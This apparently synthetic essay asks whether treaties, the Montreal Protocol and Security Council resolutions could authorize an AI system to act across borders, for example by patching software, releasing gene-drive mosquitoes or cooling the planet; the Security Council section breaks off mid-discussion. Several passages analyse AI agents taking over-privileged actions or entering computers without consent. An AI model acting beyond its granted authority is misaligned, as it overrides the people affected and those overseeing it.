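# Treaties and United Nations bodies as sources of authority for AI action on global problems

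## What it would mean to authorize an AI system to act on a global problem

To authorize an AI system internationally, states would jointly permit it to act on a problem that crosses borders, such as infectious disease, climate change or insecure software. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) describes how UN agencies already use AI to forecast drought and outbreaks of waterborne disease and to plan aid deliveries. Forecasts only provide information, but a system that altered computers, insects or the air in many countries at once would affect people who had not asked for it, so someone would need the authority to allow it. The obvious candidates for the source of that authority are treaties between states and the bodies of the United Nations, above all the General Assembly and the Security Council.

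### Why keeping out of the way is not enough

One strand of AI-safety research tries to make systems safe by having them keep out of what belongs to others. It centers on the boundary, or membrane, between an agent and its surroundings, such as the membrane of a bacterium, the limits of a person's body and mind, or the borders of a country. The forum post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that an agent's safety could largely consist of keeping its membrane intact, and calls this "bare minimum safety". An earlier post, *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, reports that David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, hopes boundaries could supply a minimal starting morality for the first AI systems ("MVP" stands for "minimum viable product").

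A system built only to that specification would do nothing about malaria. In the comments under the membranes post, a reader asks whether holding a cure and not sharing it violates a dying person's boundary. The answer is "Definitely not", because withholding a beneficial act does not count as an intervention. The same commenter thinks that destroying someone's food sources without touching their body almost surely violates no boundary either, and concludes that designers will have to add a few constructive goals, such as clean water and a hospitable atmosphere. Adding those goals brings the difficulty back, because an AI system that maintains a hospitable atmosphere affects everyone's air, and people in a Siberian port and on a Sahelian farm may want different temperatures.

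In *So I just want to check*, davidad borrows the philosopher Garrett Cullity's division of morality into concern, respect and cooperation. Concern for a child with malaria is a reason to act, and respect for the people who live in the mosquitoes' range is a reason not to act without involving them. Authorization belongs most naturally under cooperation, as a way for the people who will share the consequences to decide together.

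Anthropic has addressed a smaller version of this problem in its published guidelines for its Claude models. It instructs them never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It also holds what a model does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what someone has requested, and it counts consent as a factor in how much weight to give a possible harm. Its example of consent is a user who wants information that could harm only that user, so the person asking also bears the risk. But when a health ministry requests a release of altered mosquitoes, villagers across the border bear some of the risk, and the ministry's request does not mean they have consented.

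### Authorization and its near neighbours

An authorization is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to do something that would otherwise be wrongful or outside one's authority. For example, a surgeon who cuts a person open commits assault unless the patient has agreed, and a neighbour cannot agree on the patient's behalf. The text of an authorization is called a mandate, and it sets out the purpose, permitted means, area, duration and reporting duties.

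*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) formalizes part of this idea for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text. An action *a* is over-privileged when auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority the action exercises and *A* is the authority the user granted. In other words, the action uses some authority that the grant did not include. For example, a command to delete a user's account is wrong if the user granted only enough authority for a demonstration, but inspecting the command alone cannot reveal this. Likewise, inspecting a mosquito's genome cannot show whether anyone may release it.

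The formula takes *A* as given, though. In an office system, the customer owns the account and has an undisputed right to decide who may use it. With a global problem, the dispute is mostly about who can issue *A*. An AI system could follow its instructions exactly and still lack authorization if the body that instructed it had no right to permit the act.

Several other things can be mistaken for authorization, most easily legality. An act can be lawful only because legislators have not yet thought of it, so the absence of a prohibition does not show that anyone with the standing to permit the act has done so. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons from Baja California carrying sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms sunlight-reflecting particles. No Mexican law specifically forbade this, but nobody in Mexico had agreed to it. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced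 a ban, citing the lack of notice and consent.

Approval after the fact also falls short of authorization. The International Law Commission (1979), the UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law, debated the point while drafting rules on when a state commits a wrong. One member argued that consent stops an act from being wrongful, whereas agreement after the act is a waiver, which only mitigates the wrong. The injured state has let the matter drop, but it never had the chance to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly proposes fixing an AI system's permitted purposes and scope of authority in advance, so that limits work before an action and not as punishment for it. If a check flags a serious prohibited act, the component that executes actions must not carry it out, and the system must move to a safe state within a set maximum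 delay. The paper concedes that terms such as "harm" and "human control" are too abstract for a machine to apply mechanically, which makes it much harder to put a mandate into code.

Expert endorsement of an intervention does not authorize it. Scientists can establish that the intervention would probably work and how it might fail. UN member states have given that sort of task to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to supply evidence for national policy and international discussion. Evidence makes permission more meaningful, just as a patient's consent means more when the patient knows the risks. But a patient may still refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and evidence likewise cannot replace permission.

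The most common confusion in writing about the United Nations is between authorizing AI to act and regulating it. A limiting agreement restricts what states or companies may do, whereas a mandate permits someone to do a particular thing. The distinction holds even when the limit is built into the AI system. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for treaty-following AI, an agent that would obey the people it works for but refuse to violate a designated treaty, reasoning about possible breaches before each action. The treaty would give the agent reasons to refuse, but its tasks would still come from whoever employs it. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues likewise argue for a UN-led architecture of standards and rules for AI. Agreements on AI so far limit or describe it, and none commissions a system to act.

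### Who is involved

Any such authorization involves four parties: an authorizing body, an operator, the AI system and the people affected. Suppose a group of African governments concludes a treaty permitting the World Health Organization to run a mosquito-release programme, in which an AI system chooses the sites, sets the numbers and adjusts both as monitoring data come in. The governments are the authorizing body. The World Health Organization is the operator, meaning the state, company or international body that runs the system under the mandate. The system itself holds no office and cannot pay compensation. The people affected are those who live among the mosquitoes, and they take part in this arrangement only through their governments.

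The choice of operator matters because somebody has to answer for mistakes. International law's rules for human agents give some guidance. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey instructions. A state that borrows another country's medical unit to fight an epidemic can also become responsible for the unit if it places the unit under its own orders and has it exercise public powers. Applying these rules to software is a fairly short extrapolation, since a state that ran an AI system could not easily excuse itself by saying the system had exceeded its instructions. An international operator is harder to hold to account. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues point out that the UN answers only to international law, so national and regional rules on AI do not apply to its own systems. A farmer with a grievance against a UN-run programme might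 find that no court at home would hear it.

### Three actions and the people they reach

**Repairing insecure software worldwide.** An AI system would search widely used programs for security flaws, write patches, and install them on machines whose owners had not done so. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia did a crude version of this. It broke into Windows computers, removed a hostile worm named Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch, but the traffic it generated clogged networks. Even a system that avoided this problem would enter computers in every connected country, which most legal systems treat as a crime when the owner has not agreed. It would directly affect the owners and users of those machines, including hospitals and factories where an unplanned restart can stop equipment, and governments that would regard entry into their own networks as an intrusion. It would also benefit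 everyone whom attackers would otherwise have harmed through the unrepaired machines. In principle, each owner could decide separately whether to consent, because the system can skip a machine whose owner refuses.

**Releasing gene-drive mosquitoes against malaria.** An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, so it can spread a trait through a wild population even if the trait harms its carriers. A drive that makes females sterile could collapse a population of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, and another kind could make them unable to pass on the parasite. Mosquitoes mate across borders and the wind carries them, so a release in one country may spread to its neighbours. It would affect people living within the range of the target species and its interbreeding relatives, whichever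 government they have, but would hardly affect people in Norway. No household or village could opt out on its own. Recalling the insects would be very difficult because designs for reversing a drive depend on releasing another drive.

**Cooling the planet with reflective particles.** Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another substance into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, where the resulting particles would scatter a small share of sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally, cooling the Earth's surface by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. An AI system would decide how much to release and at which latitudes in order to hold a chosen temperature. Winds carry material released over the tropics around the globe within weeks and towards the poles over months, so the action would affect everyone alive, and no country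 could opt out. The effects would differ from place to place because rainfall would shift along with temperature. If the releases stopped, the particles would fall out within a couple of years, but if greenhouse gases had kept accumulating, the suppressed warming would return quickly. People born after the decision would therefore have to continue the releases or face that warming. A single wealthy state could probably do this alone, which is one reason the question of permission is pressing.

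Consent would therefore naturally come from the machine's owner for software, from a region for the mosquitoes, and from the whole world for the particles. In all three cases, existing procedures for granting permission go through states.

### How states give permission

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. After negotiators settle the text, governments sign it. For most important treaties, signing signals an intention to join but does not yet bind a state to the full terms. The state commits to those terms by ratifying the treaty, after whatever step its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition in its text, usually a certain number of ratifications. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October, once the five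 states with permanent seats on the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

Under the rule of state consent, a treaty binds a state only if that state has agreed to it. If forty governments signed a treaty permitting a release of mosquitoes on their territories, it would not authorize a release in a country that had not signed. A state can, however, agree in advance to accept decisions that others will make later, even if it objects to them. The UN Charter is a treaty of this kind, and it gives the Security Council much more of this power than the General Assembly.

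Each of the 193 United Nations member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, decisions on important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds of the members present and voting; other decisions need a simple majority. The Assembly can discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope, but it mostly makes recommendations. It can bind members on the organization's internal business, such as each country's share of the budget. If a question of international peace calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. An Assembly resolution in favour of cooling the planet would show that many governments approved, but it would not oblige any government to accept the result.

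The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour and the concurrence of the permanent five, so any of them can veto it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Seven members can also block a decision without a veto by withholding their votes. Members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 24 that it acts on their behalf, so a state that joined decades ago has in a sense consented to resolutions it now opposes.

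The strongest of these powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order binding measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, or authorize military action if those would be inadequate. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council has used these powers to let states act in a country without its government's consent. Whether a mosquito-borne disease or an unpatched server could count as a threat to the peace is much less settled.

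### Where the disagreement lies

Many people who write about AI and international institutions hold, or come close to holding, that multilateral approval is the best authority available. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate according to general principles of conduct. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, writes as someone who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, and he sees the organization as well placed to broker agreements on the role of AI in health, climate and food security. His concern is accountable deployment, so citing him in support of commissioning an AI system stretches his argument. The argument for multilateral approval is that if governments do not decide together, the likely alternative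 is that one government or one company decides alone. But multilateral approval may still not be good enough, and Natorski notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main collaborations on AI governance.

A more demanding view requires popular authorization, meaning permission that can be traced to the people affected and not just to their governments. Part of the motive for it also comes from Oweke, who complains that companies and governments deploy AI across borders with no accountability to the populations affected. The Charter's preamble illustrates the gap between peoples and governments, since it opens in the name of "the peoples of the United Nations" but ends with their "respective Governments" agreeing to the text. Yet if every affected person had to agree, one refusal would stop the cooling of the planet, and those who suffered most from the heat would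 have had no more say over that outcome than anyone else. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain how a people, as distinct from each person in it, can give permission.

Others reply that requiring international approval would block urgently needed help. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in sub-Saharan Africa, and no delegation has to defend the deaths that occur during years of negotiation. A passer-by who breaks a window to pull a child out of a burning house does not look for the owner first. The argument is most persuasive for software repair, where attackers may exploit a flaw within days and a faulty patch can often be withdrawn. It is weaker for actions that are harder to undo. The passer-by has no time to ask and breaks only a window, which can be replaced, whereas a gene drive takes years to develop and test, and its developers could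 seek permission during those years. The argument does seem to show that refusing permission, or never getting round to giving it, is also a decision with victims, and that an authorization procedure has to be quick enough to be worth using.

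## The Montreal Protocol as a treaty that can bind a dissenting minority

If every government had to agree to every decision about an AI system's work, permission would often come too late to be useful. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the best-known treaty with a partial solution to this problem. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A state that ratifies the Protocol accepts the cuts in the text and agrees that a qualified majority of the parties (the states that have joined) can later deepen those cuts over its objection. The Protocol limits what states may do and does not authorize anyone to act inside another country. But if states can consent in advance to limits that they may later vote against, perhaps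 they could also consent in advance to decisions about what an AI system may do.

### What the parties promised

The main chemicals at issue were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam insulation. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported an unexpectedly large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

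The Protocol limits how much of these chemicals each state may produce and consume, and each government enforces the limit at home through licences, quotas or bans. To compare chemicals, the parties weight each one by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. For a group of chemicals, a country's production level is

P = Σ mᵢ × ODPᵢ

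where mᵢ is the number of tonnes of chemical i that it made that year. Its consumption level is P plus imports minus exports, weighted in the same way. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) has a production level of 180 and may choose which of them to cut first.

The original text, reproduced in the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, required industrialized countries only to halve CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels. Negotiators made this cut automatic unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it. Later decisions turned most of the limits into complete phase-outs, with small exemptions for purposes such as medical inhalers and servicing old equipment.

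| Substances | Industrialized countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | ended by 1996 | ended by 2010 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | ended by 1994 | ended by 2010 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | ended by 2005 | ended by 2015 |
| HCFCs (the first replacements for CFCs) | ended by 2020 | to end by 2030 |
| HFCs (later replacements, under the Kigali Amendment) | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

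The later dates in the right-hand column come from Article 5, which originally let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the first controlled substances per person per year. About 147 of the 198 parties now have Article 5 status.

Developing countries also wanted money. Under Article 10, which the parties rewrote in London in 1990, industrialized countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Seven industrialized and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. Article 5 acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on this funding and on the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps may notify the Secretariat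 that inadequate support prevents it from complying, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

That link matters more now that the Fund is shrinking. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is a little over half the panel's lower estimate. At the previous year's meeting, the United States complained repeatedly that the previous sum was too high, according to *An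 urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

Article 4 gave states a different reason to join. Parties had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost most of its suppliers and customers. But the parties could exempt a non-party if they found at a meeting that it was complying with the controls, so the trade rules penalized continued use of the chemicals more than refusal to sign.

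### How a majority tightens the limits

Article 2(9) allows the parties to bind a dissenting minority. At least every four years, expert panels assess the ozone layer and the available alternatives to the controlled chemicals. Based on these assessments, the parties can consider an adjustment, which deepens or speeds up cuts in substances the treaty already covers. The Secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, in the wording reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties. The adjustment binds all parties, normally six months after the notice, under a provision quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to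 Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. An ordinary adjustment therefore takes at least a year from proposal to legal force.

Under the 1987 text, a change needed a two-thirds majority, and the states in that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few industrialized countries could therefore block any change. The London Amendment kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption condition with a requirement that more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the industrialized countries voting be in favor.

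At today's numbers the double majority mainly protects industrialized countries. If every party voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes. Even if all 51 or so industrialized parties supported it, at least 81 of the 147 developing countries would have to as well, which is already a majority of them. Developing countries have enough votes to reach 132 on their own, but they would still need about 26 industrialized countries to agree.

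Extending the treaty to new substances or new kinds of obligation requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At their 1997 meeting in Montreal, the parties adjusted the schedules for substances already under control and amended the treaty to require licences for imports and exports. The depositary notice for that meeting, held in the University of Oregon's treaty database, sets out the conditions for each change to take effect. The adjustments took effect for every party in June 1998. The amendment came into force in November 1999, after twenty ratifications, and only for the states that had ratified it.

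The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how long this can take. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted as replacements for CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Because the Protocol did not yet cover them, the parties could not use an adjustment. The amendment had 169 parties on 7 November 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). Madagascar became the 174th in August 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). That left 24 parties to the Protocol outside the amendment almost ten years after its adoption. Iran is one of them, and its delegate told the November 2026 meeting that US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

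Legal writers generally describe the adjustments as adopted by consensus, and there seems to be no record of a vote on any of them. If so, no state has yet had to apply a cut that it voted against. The possibility of a vote may still have helped states reach consensus, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain for a concession and then join the others, but this is hard to verify. The Protocol is therefore better evidence that states will agree to majority rule than that they will comply when outvoted.

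### Whether agreeing in advance is enough

The legal case for treating an adjustment as consented to is that each state could read Article 2(9) before ratifying, and that the article lets a majority change the pace of a phase-out but not add a chemical. Under Article 19, a party may also withdraw on one year's notice once it has spent four years under the first CFC limits. Staying in is therefore a kind of continuing choice, although a state that left would face the trade restrictions.

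Those trade restrictions are also the main reason to doubt that states joined freely. A small country that imported all its refrigerators may have joined, and accepted the voting rule, because it needed to keep importing them. Under international law, a threat of force invalidates a treaty but economic pressure generally does not. A critic could reply that the states that wrote that legal rule exert such pressure more often than they suffer it. This complaint is fairly weak in the ozone case, because the pressure pushed states to stop harming others and the Fund paid much of the cost of stopping. It would be stronger if states used trade restrictions to make a country accept gene-drive mosquitoes.

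Domestic courts may also resist delegation. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an American environmental group argued that the US government had violated the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide. A federal appeals court held that these decisions were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce. It added that treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts, because an international body would be making American law without Congress. Congress had separately defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments. So a government that wants to consent in advance to a body's later decisions may have to pass a statute as well as ratify a treaty.

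### What the treaty has achieved

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, measured by the production and consumption that governments report. Atmospheric levels fall more slowly because CFCs persist for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

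The commonly used recovery dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists have released the executive summary of a new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

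The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, which scientists attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

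A more serious concern is the Protocol's original exemption for chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, meaning raw material for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of feedstock would escape into the air. The study puts the real rate at about 3.6 per cent and finds that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but could not reach agreement (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Because the exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, closing it would probably take an amendment,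 which a majority could not impose on the other parties.

### Illegal CFC-11 and how scientists found it

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain an increase that large, so somebody was probably making it again.

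Campaign investigators then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and eighteen companies admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which lie downwind of the Chinese coast, to estimate where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global rise, and perhaps more. Few stations could detect sources elsewhere, so the origin of the rest is uncertain. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

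The episode ended in success, but the official reporting system had missed the problem for about five years. Scientists caught it by measuring the air instead of relying on what governments said about their factories. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, also remain well above what countries report. The discrepancy was among the more contentious items at the parties' 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. For an AI system, the operator's own logs would be the equivalent of those national reports, so the states that authorized the system would want someone else to measure what it did.

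The correction was also left to China. The other parties sent no inspectors into Shandong and had no authority under the Protocol to close a factory there.

### What carries over to an AI system

Advance consent to later votes on a fixed subject seems to carry over best from the Protocol. Suppose the African governments in the mosquito example agreed to releases of one species, in listed regions and below a yearly ceiling. They could allow a later vote to lower the ceiling or suspend the programme, and require fresh ratification for any other species. They could also borrow the Protocol's double majority and require support from both the countries where malaria is common and those that would receive the insects but gain little. A vote to raise the ceiling would be harder to defend, because it would expose the outvoted governments to more of the risk they had objected to, whereas a party outvoted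 under the Protocol gets more of the protection it joined to obtain.

A treaty on planetary cooling could also pay countries, but their claims would be harder to verify. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund covers costs that an accountant can check, such as new machinery for a factory. A fund for countries affected by planetary cooling would have to decide whether the particles caused a particular drought, and scientists might not be able to tell.

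Parties to the Montreal Protocol also tightened its limits in light of the science. They went from a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records the 1992 adjustments as binding on all parties. States could similarly tie an AI system's limits to regular assessments of its effects. But a procedure that takes a year is too slow to approve individual software patches, so states would have to set general conditions in advance and let the system choose its repairs within them.

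The Protocol offers much less support for acting inside a state that has refused. When the parties tighten a limit, every government changes its own law and deals with its own factories. An outvoted government controls how the cut happens on its territory and, as a last resort, can fail to comply and face the consequences. Aircraft could release particles into the stratosphere without that government's cooperation, so it could not stop them by refusing to cooperate. A state that quits the Montreal Protocol is free of its obligations after a year, but a state that quit a cooling agreement would still be affected by the particles.

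The majority in the ozone case was also stopping an intrusion, since CFC factories were damaging a layer of the atmosphere that protects everyone, and nobody had agreed to that. Supporters of cooling could answer that greenhouse gases are an intrusion too, and that the particles would partly undo it. That argument has some weight, especially for countries that suffer badly from heat. But a country that has emitted very little and expects to lose rainfall would bear the side effects of a remedy for other people's pollution, and agreeing to cut emissions does not show that it accepts those side effects.

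Two parts of the ozone regime come closer to the three example actions. The first is the work that UN agencies and the World Bank do inside developing countries with the Multilateral Fund's money, converting factories and training technicians. They work with the host government's agreement, so they are a good model for an AI system that repairs computers in a country whose government has asked for help, but not for one that enters a country uninvited. The second is the treaty's scientific panel, whose 2026 assessment covers how putting reflective particles into the stratosphere would affect ozone. Sulphate particles speed up some of the reactions that destroy ozone, so the parties have a legitimate interest in any such programme. That could give them grounds to restrict it, but they have no power under the Protocol to commission it.

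### Why agreement was easier for ozone

Even for a treaty that limits something, the Protocol had unusual advantages. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter, so governments knew whom to regulate. The harm was measurable, and it threatened the countries that would pay to prevent it, whereas the richest governments have no comparable stake in ending malaria. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that continued CFC emissions could cause more than 150 million extra skin cancers, and over 3 million deaths, among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075.

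The common claim that substitutes for CFCs were available is partly hindsight, since the candidates companies had in 1987 were expensive and unproven. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told the US Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but later that month the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty probably helped produce the substitutes by assuring manufacturers of a market for them. This is encouraging for other problems where the technology is not ready, but it worked because the companies that lost the CFC business could sell the replacements.

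The parties could also start small. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, called the Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). Governments accepted limited cuts, saw that industry coped, and then agreed to deeper ones. An AI system that repairs software could likewise start with one kind of machine in a few willing countries. Cooling could start with small releases, although these might be too weak to show much about a full programme's effects. A self-sustaining gene drive is the hardest to start cautiously, because a small release may spread as far as a large one.

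## Security Council authorizations to act without every state's consent

The UN Security Council can authorize action on a state's territory without its government's consent, as it did with military action against Iraq in 1990 and in Libya in 2011. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit over a government's objection, but they cannot permit anyone to act on its territory. If any existing body could permit an operator to run an AI system in a country whose government had refused, it would be the Council. But its members have used their power to authorize such action mostly for armed conflict, and the states they authorized have sometimes interpreted the permission very broadly.

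### From a finding to a binding decision

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, the first step under Chapter VII. The Charter does not define such a threat. Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a study for an association of international lawyers, describes this finding as discretionary. The Council never has to make it, and no member state can challenge it afterwards. The Council can therefore bring a new kind of problem within its powers with nine votes and no veto.

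Article 41 covers the measures short of force that the Council may then take, and its list of examples is open-ended. In 1993 the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although the Charter does not mention such tribunals. In 1995 the tribunal's own appeals chamber held that Article 41 allowed this. The Charter was written too early to mention software, but by the same reasoning the Council could plausibly use Article 41 to give orders about computer networks, or even to create a body that runs an AI system.

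Article 42 covers military action. The Council does not have to try other measures first if it considers they would be inadequate.

Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 48 lets the Council assign that work to all of them or only to some. Article 103 gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over their other treaties. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand over two men whom the United States and Britain accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aviation crimes allowed it to try them at home. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, declined to protect Libya from the order while the case continued, because at first sight the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the treaty.

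It is less clear that a permission has the same priority. Article 103 mentions only obligations, and a state acting under an authorization is usually free not to act. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that a Council authorization allowed British forces in Iraq to detain a man, Hilal Al-Jedda, without trial despite the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2011, reasoning that judges should presume the Council does not intend states to breach human rights unless it says so clearly. An operator that relied on a Council permission to set aside an environmental treaty would probably face the same argument.

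Lawyers also disagree about which Council texts are binding. Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council, concludes that the Council makes binding decisions mainly through resolutions and that its press statements are not binding. A resolution can be binding without naming Chapter VII, which became important in the case of Gaza.

### Why the Council depends on volunteers

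The Charter was meant to give the Council troops. Under Article 43, members promised to make forces available through special agreements, which the Council would negotiate "as soon as possible", but the Council and members never concluded any. Vinuesa blames Cold War politics and abuse of the veto. Apart from peacekeeping missions, which the UN itself commands, the Council has therefore permitted willing states to act in its place.

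The practice began with Korea in 1950. The Soviet delegation was boycotting the Council and so could not veto its recommendation that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. The Council also asked members to put their forces under American command and allowed that command, which still exists, to fly the UN flag.

Such an authorization does not oblige any state to take part. Vinuesa explains that a binding order to fight Iraq in 1990 would have had no chance of adoption, because most members were unwilling or unable to join in. But an authorization does restrict states that stay out. In the view of the Institut de droit international, set out in its 2011 resolution *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, they must not interfere with an operation that the Council has authorized and that keeps to its terms. The state targeted by the operation loses its ordinary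 legal right to resist.

The Security Council has no AI system, engineers, insectaries or high-altitude aircraft of its own. It would have to find an operator, probably a wealthy state or a company based in one, and the value of its authorization would depend on how well it could control that operator afterwards.

### Iraq and the permission with no end date

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed economic sanctions four days later. On 29 November it adopted Resolution 678, with Cuba and Yemen voting against and China abstaining. The resolution authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce the earlier resolutions and "to restore international peace and security in the area", unless Iraq complied with those resolutions by 15 January 1991. The Council now usually authorizes force with the phrase "all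 necessary means", without using the word "force".

A coalition under American command drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait by the end of February. In April the Council set terms for a ceasefire, including the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The Council had put no end date on the authorization in Resolution 678, and had asked the states concerned only to keep it regularly informed. Vinuesa calls the resolution an "open mandate" and considers the Council's supervision of it rather illusory.

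In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq and removed its government. They argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended the Council's 1990 authorization to use force, and that Iraq's failure to meet the disarmament terms had revived it. Most international lawyers rejected this argument. They replied that only the Council could decide that its own ceasefire had failed, and that it had just declined to support a new resolution permitting force. The Institut's 2011 resolution directly addresses the revival argument by barring anyone from invoking an old authorization beyond its specific objectives, time and scope.

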